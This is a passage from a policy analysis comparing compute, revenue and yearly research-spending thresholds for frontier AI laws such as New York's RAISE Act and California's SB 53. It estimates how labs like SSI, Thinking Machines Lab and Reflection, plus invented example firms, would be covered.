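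Because the act kept the 10^26 condition, it would have excluded Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling and Reflection's Beam, just as California's SB 53 does. In some ways it was narrower than SB 53. A very efficient run of 10^26 operations might cost only $83 million, too little to meet the cost condition. The act was also limited to a developer that "has trained" a frontier model and did not mention runs in progress, so Reflection could have been halfway through an enormous run without being covered. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, concluded that xAI's Grok 3 was probably the only model then above 10^26 operations.

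But for a lab like SSI, the original act was much stricter than SB 53. It had no revenue condition, and its definition of "deploy" included using a model in-house. If SSI had trained a model for $140 million, it would have needed a written safety protocol before its staff used the model for most purposes. It could not have used the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation.

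The definition of "deploy" excluded training, developing and evaluating "the frontier model". Read literally, that exception would not have covered using one model to build its successor, which is probably what SSI would most want to do with a model. But the act applied only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York State. SSI has no known office there, so the act might not have applied to it anyway.

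Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it the next year, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. Most of the amendments copied California's law, so a company can now use much the same compliance programme in both states. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also follows California's language, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Uniformity is a good reason for states to share a test, but that test could just as easily have been based on spending.

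### The argument for yearly spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a broader test than New York's: $1 billion in past or planned yearly research spending. The total includes salaries, data and experiments as well as the final training run. Their sample statute counts only research aimed at a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better, so a supermarket's spending on a delivery model would not count, however large it was.

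The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. A legislature could choose a different sum, count only spending on compute, or cover any developer that passes either a compute threshold or a research threshold. It could also keep a threshold for individual models, such as 10^26 operations or $100 million in training compute, and impose duties on the whole firm when one of its models meets it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their case against relying on the model alone with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI improved it mainly through reinforcement learning and by giving it more time to work on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A developer can also run dozens of small models together, or pair a highly capable agent that lacks information about pathogens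 with a weaker model that has it. A test applied to each model separately could miss these combinations, but the developer's research budget pays for all of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect budgets to change more slowly than training methods, so legislators would not have to revise a spending threshold as often.

A developer could try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, using tests such as those for common control in banking law. They also think a sham division would be obvious, because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. This second argument is weaker for a secretive lab whose spending outsiders don't know.

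They find it harder to answer the objection that a high threshold would miss dangerous models from developers that spend less. They argue that the biggest developers would still need their own rules if such models became common, but admit they have no "very good answer" for everyone else. This objection is the more serious one for low-revenue labs, because a $1 billion threshold would leave out a lab that built a dangerous model on a yearly budget of $300 million.

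### Critics of spending tests

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 newsletter essay, argues that the money spent on a model is a worse guide to its performance than training compute. Two labs can pay very different prices for the same number of operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly says that measures of cost other than training compute are hard to apply consistently across developers. Both criticisms concern the cost of a single model, so they are stronger objections to New York's test than to one based on a yearly research budget.

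Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write a definition based on models' dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. She cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a compute threshold meant for a handful of models would soon cover many ordinary ones.

A capability test would measure the risk most directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring heavier duties. A spending test creates no such incentive, because a lab's spending doesn't depend on what its tests find. The Transformer essay adds that someone has to decide which models to test, and that testing every new model would ruin many startups.

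Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that pretraining on ever more data may stop being the main source of progress, and that regulators should therefore also monitor other inputs, including data and the computing that models use to answer questions. A research budget already includes some of these inputs, but it would not show how much computing customers use.

### How closely spending follows capability

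The best evidence concerns training compute, which is only part of what a lab spends. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They predicted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, from its training compute, release period and developer. They attributed what these factors did not explain to the individual model.

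Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to lift a score from 50 to 69 per cent. Compute explained only 32 per cent of the differences in performance across all the models, but 80 to 90 per cent at the frontier. The compute behind the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. So a lab that wants to build the world's best model with current methods will very probably need an enormous amount of compute.

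The link is much weaker below the frontier. Among large developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold over the period. MMLU-Pro measures knowledge and reasoning rather than danger, and the data end before developers relied on reinforcement learning as heavily as they do now.

A separate question is how much a lab's total spending indicates about its training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs that produced their released models. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed on the stock market. The last column is the product of the two figures before it.

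| Company and period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

New York's test counted only final training runs, so it would have excluded 77 to 90 per cent of this spending, which paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The estimates are rough, and most of the uncertainty in MiniMax's share comes from one video model.

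These shares can be used to convert between a yearly budget and a compute threshold. If a run of 10^26 operations costs $140 million and accounts for 9.6 to 22.6 per cent of a lab's research computing, the lab spends about $620 million to $1.46 billion a year on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold is therefore roughly equivalent to California's 10^26 operations. A threshold of $100 million a year would correspond to a run of about 10^25 operations, which is the European Union's threshold. Three companies are too few for a reliable conversion, and a lab that spread its money over several models would have smaller runs.

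Final training runs can also use less compute even as models improve. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though the industry kept adding computing capacity. A law based only on the final run would have treated GPT-5 as the smaller concern.

A spending test should leave out computing used to serve customers. OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI spends so much that it would be covered either way, but a cloud company could spend $1 billion a year running other developers' models without training any of its own.

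A spending test would catch young labs that a revenue test would miss. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax earned $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and spent $142 million on research computing, or $2.68 for every dollar of sales. Z.ai spent $6.78 per dollar of sales in the first half of that year. Anthropic, which had many more customers, spent about 91 cents over the whole year. The Anthropic figures came from press reports. They imply that it spent $6.8 billion on all computing in 2025, fairly close to the $7.33 billion later given in the company's own accounts. No comparable leaks or accounts exist for SSI.

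### A lab that says it needs less computing

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever also said that SSI had enough compute to prove that its approach worked. He pointed out that researchers built AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the deep-learning boom, on two chips. He said no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. He accepted that building the best system takes more.

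Patel replied that the transformer became important only as researchers confirmed it worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel also cited estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that larger labs have to divide their computing among many more projects.

A lab that tests an idea on 64 chips spends too little to meet any plausible threshold, but it probably has no dangerous model yet. Its spending rises when it scales the idea up to build a powerful model. SSI seems to have reached that stage, since its agreement with Nvidia (2026) is meant to increase its computing tenfold.

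A spending threshold could miss a lab whose method is so efficient that even its full-sized model is cheap to train. Mertens and colleagues found that one of a company's models could be about 41 times as efficient as another, after allowing for when each came out. If SSI had the same advantage, it would pay about $3.4 million for a run that normally costs $140 million. At the shares in the table above, its yearly research computing might then cost only $15 million to $36 million, and any threshold low enough to cover that would also cover ordinary startups.

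Mertens and colleagues' results for frontier models suggest that such a leap is unlikely. But their sample contains only released models built with broadly similar methods, so the results are weak evidence about a lab that has found a new method.

### What counts as spending

Larch, the invented lab, spends $900 million on rented chips in its first year. Suppose $30 million of that goes to serving its few customers and $870 million to building models, and that Larch also pays its researchers $150 million. Each row of the table adds one more item to the total above it.

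| What the law counts | Larch's total |
|---|---|
| The final training run, as in New York's original test | $280 million |
| Also a large run that failed | $370 million |
| Also computing to generate synthetic training data | $470 million |
| Also smaller experiments | $870 million |
| Also researchers' pay | $1.02 billion |

Larch would exceed a $500 million threshold only if the law counted its spending on experiments, and a $1 billion threshold only if the law also counted salaries.

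*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting all the computing and technical costs of a project, including failed branches, discarded models and synthetic data. The authors exclude staff costs, so their total would be $870 million. They reject advice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to count only the training that leads directly to the finished model, because developers could then move costs into whatever the law exempts. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of less than $6 million excluded the cost of training a stronger model that it had learned from.

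They would allow two exemptions. A developer would not have to count the cost of models and data that others published for free, because those costs are hard to trace and anyone can use the results. To stop a lab from publishing a half-finished model and then exempting its cost, regulators could still count anything the lab itself had released in roughly the previous six months. If Thinking Machines Lab began a new model in December 2026 using Inkling, which it released that July, it would have to include Inkling's cost.

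The second exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data. Casper and colleagues include it to avoid discouraging safety work. A lab like SSI, which describes its purpose as safe superintelligence, might try to use it to exempt much of its research. But the exemption would not cover work that also makes a model more capable, and the lab would have to justify each claim in a report that a regulator could audit.

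The same report would itemize the lab's costs and explain any estimates. Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the duties. Otherwise a developer can trade one for the other, for example by replacing expensive human-written text with model-generated text, which is cheap but takes a lot of computing. New York's original definition required a model to exceed both thresholds, so a developer could avoid the duties by staying under either one.

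Discounts and free computing create another loophole. If a chipmaker rented Larch its chips at half price, Larch's bill for building models would fall from $870 million to $435 million, although it had done the same work. New York's original act dealt with this well by pricing computing at the average published rate for American cloud services when training began, so free credits from an investor would have counted in full.

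Market prices also help when a lab buys its chips. Thinking Machines Lab agreed in March 2026 to buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes 'significant' investment in Mira Murati's Thinking Machines* (2026). Suppose the lab pays $3 billion in 2027 for chips that last five years. A law that counts payments would put the lab above a $1 billion threshold in 2027 and perhaps never again, while a law that spreads the cost evenly would count $600 million a year. If the law instead counted the cost of renting the chips for the hours the lab used them in research, the total would track that use. Published estimates already have this timing problem. Epoch AI worked partly from reports of $1 billion in OpenAI research computing that the company had spread over "multiple years".

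Thinking Machines Lab's customers use its Tinker service to train models on the lab's computers. This training is not the lab's own research, so a law would need to specify whether the lab's spending on computing for it counts toward the trigger.

When a lab is part of a larger group, its computing is hard to separate from the rest of the group's. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the lab, cloud customers and its other products. Google could tell a regulator, but it would have some freedom in deciding which chips to count as the lab's.

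As computing gets cheaper, more labs can afford 10^26 operations, so a compute threshold covers more of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that California's legislators added the $100 million cost condition to SB 1047 partly to prevent this. But a fixed sum also buys more computing each year, so a spending threshold can stop covering runs of the same size. If prices fell by 30 per cent, a $140 million run would cost $98 million a year later and fall outside New York's original definition. Casper and colleagues suggest that officials review thresholds every three to six months. A yearly review would be easier to manage and would give companies more time to plan.

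### A combined rule applied to four firms

Suppose a law covers any firm with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, or with AI development spending above a stated sum. Development spending means research computing at market prices plus researchers' pay. The firms' duties in 2027 would then depend on their figures for 2026, which have to be estimated for all three labs:

- SSI's computing cost about $500 million a year before Nvidia's investment, by the rough estimate above. Fifty staff at $500,000 each bring the total to $525 million.
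- Thinking Machines Lab's final runs for its two 2026 models would have cost about $22 million to $36 million at $140 million per 10^26 operations. If those runs were 9.6 to 22.6 per cent of its research computing, it spent about $100 million to $370 million, plus staff.
- Reflection's contract with SpaceX would cost it $900 million from July to the end of the year. Its 230 staff would add about $115 million. But Rallies' *Nvidia Backs Reflection in $150M/Month SpaceXAI Deal and Unveils Robotics Safety System* mentions an initial ramp period. If that meant half-price payments for the first three months, the total would be about $790 million instead of just over $1 billion.

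The fourth firm is Harrow, the invented supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales, which spends $2 million a year on its delivery model. The first three columns of results leave out the 10^26 condition.

| Firm | Sum of $100 million | Sum of $500 million | Sum of $1 billion | Any of these sums, with the 10^26 condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Covered | Covered, narrowly | Not covered | Not unless it has begun a run that large |
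| Thinking Machines Lab | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not on the models it has released |
| Reflection AI | Covered | Covered | Could go either way | Not unless Beam's successor is that large |
| Harrow | Covered because of its sales | Covered because of its sales | Covered because of its sales | Not covered |

The estimate for SSI is the weakest of the three. Its spending would be below $500 million if it had left most of its money in the bank, and could already be above $1 billion if it spent Nvidia's money quickly.

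Keeping the 10^26 condition would exclude companies like Harrow, but the size of the spending threshold would then hardly matter. A lab that trains a model with that much compute probably spends at least $620 million a year on research computing, so it would usually exceed a threshold of $100 million or $500 million. The rule would improve on SB 53 only for labs that have crossed the compute threshold without earning much, which might include SSI. Without the condition, the rule would cover labs before they began a very large training run, but it would also cover thousands of companies like Harrow.

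The law could avoid that choice by dropping the 10^26 condition and covering firms with more than $500 million in revenue only if they have also spent at least $50 million developing general-purpose AI. This small change would exclude Harrow without changing the results for the three labs.

A lower spending threshold would cover more small developers. On the figures above, MiniMax and Z.ai would both exceed a threshold of $100 million but not one of $500 million. Covering them may not be a mistake, since a lab can develop a strong model on a few hundred million dollars a year. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, was one of the models that Reflection hoped to compete with when it built Beam.

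A higher sum works better if the law also counts planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. Reflection would pay SpaceX $1.8 billion in 2027 if it kept the contract all year, so its planned spending would already exceed $1 billion on 1 January. SSI's probably would too if it intended to use most of the tenfold increase that year. At the rental cost estimated from SpaceX's spending, Thinking Machines Lab would reach $1 billion by using about 15 per cent of its planned gigawatt for research throughout the year.
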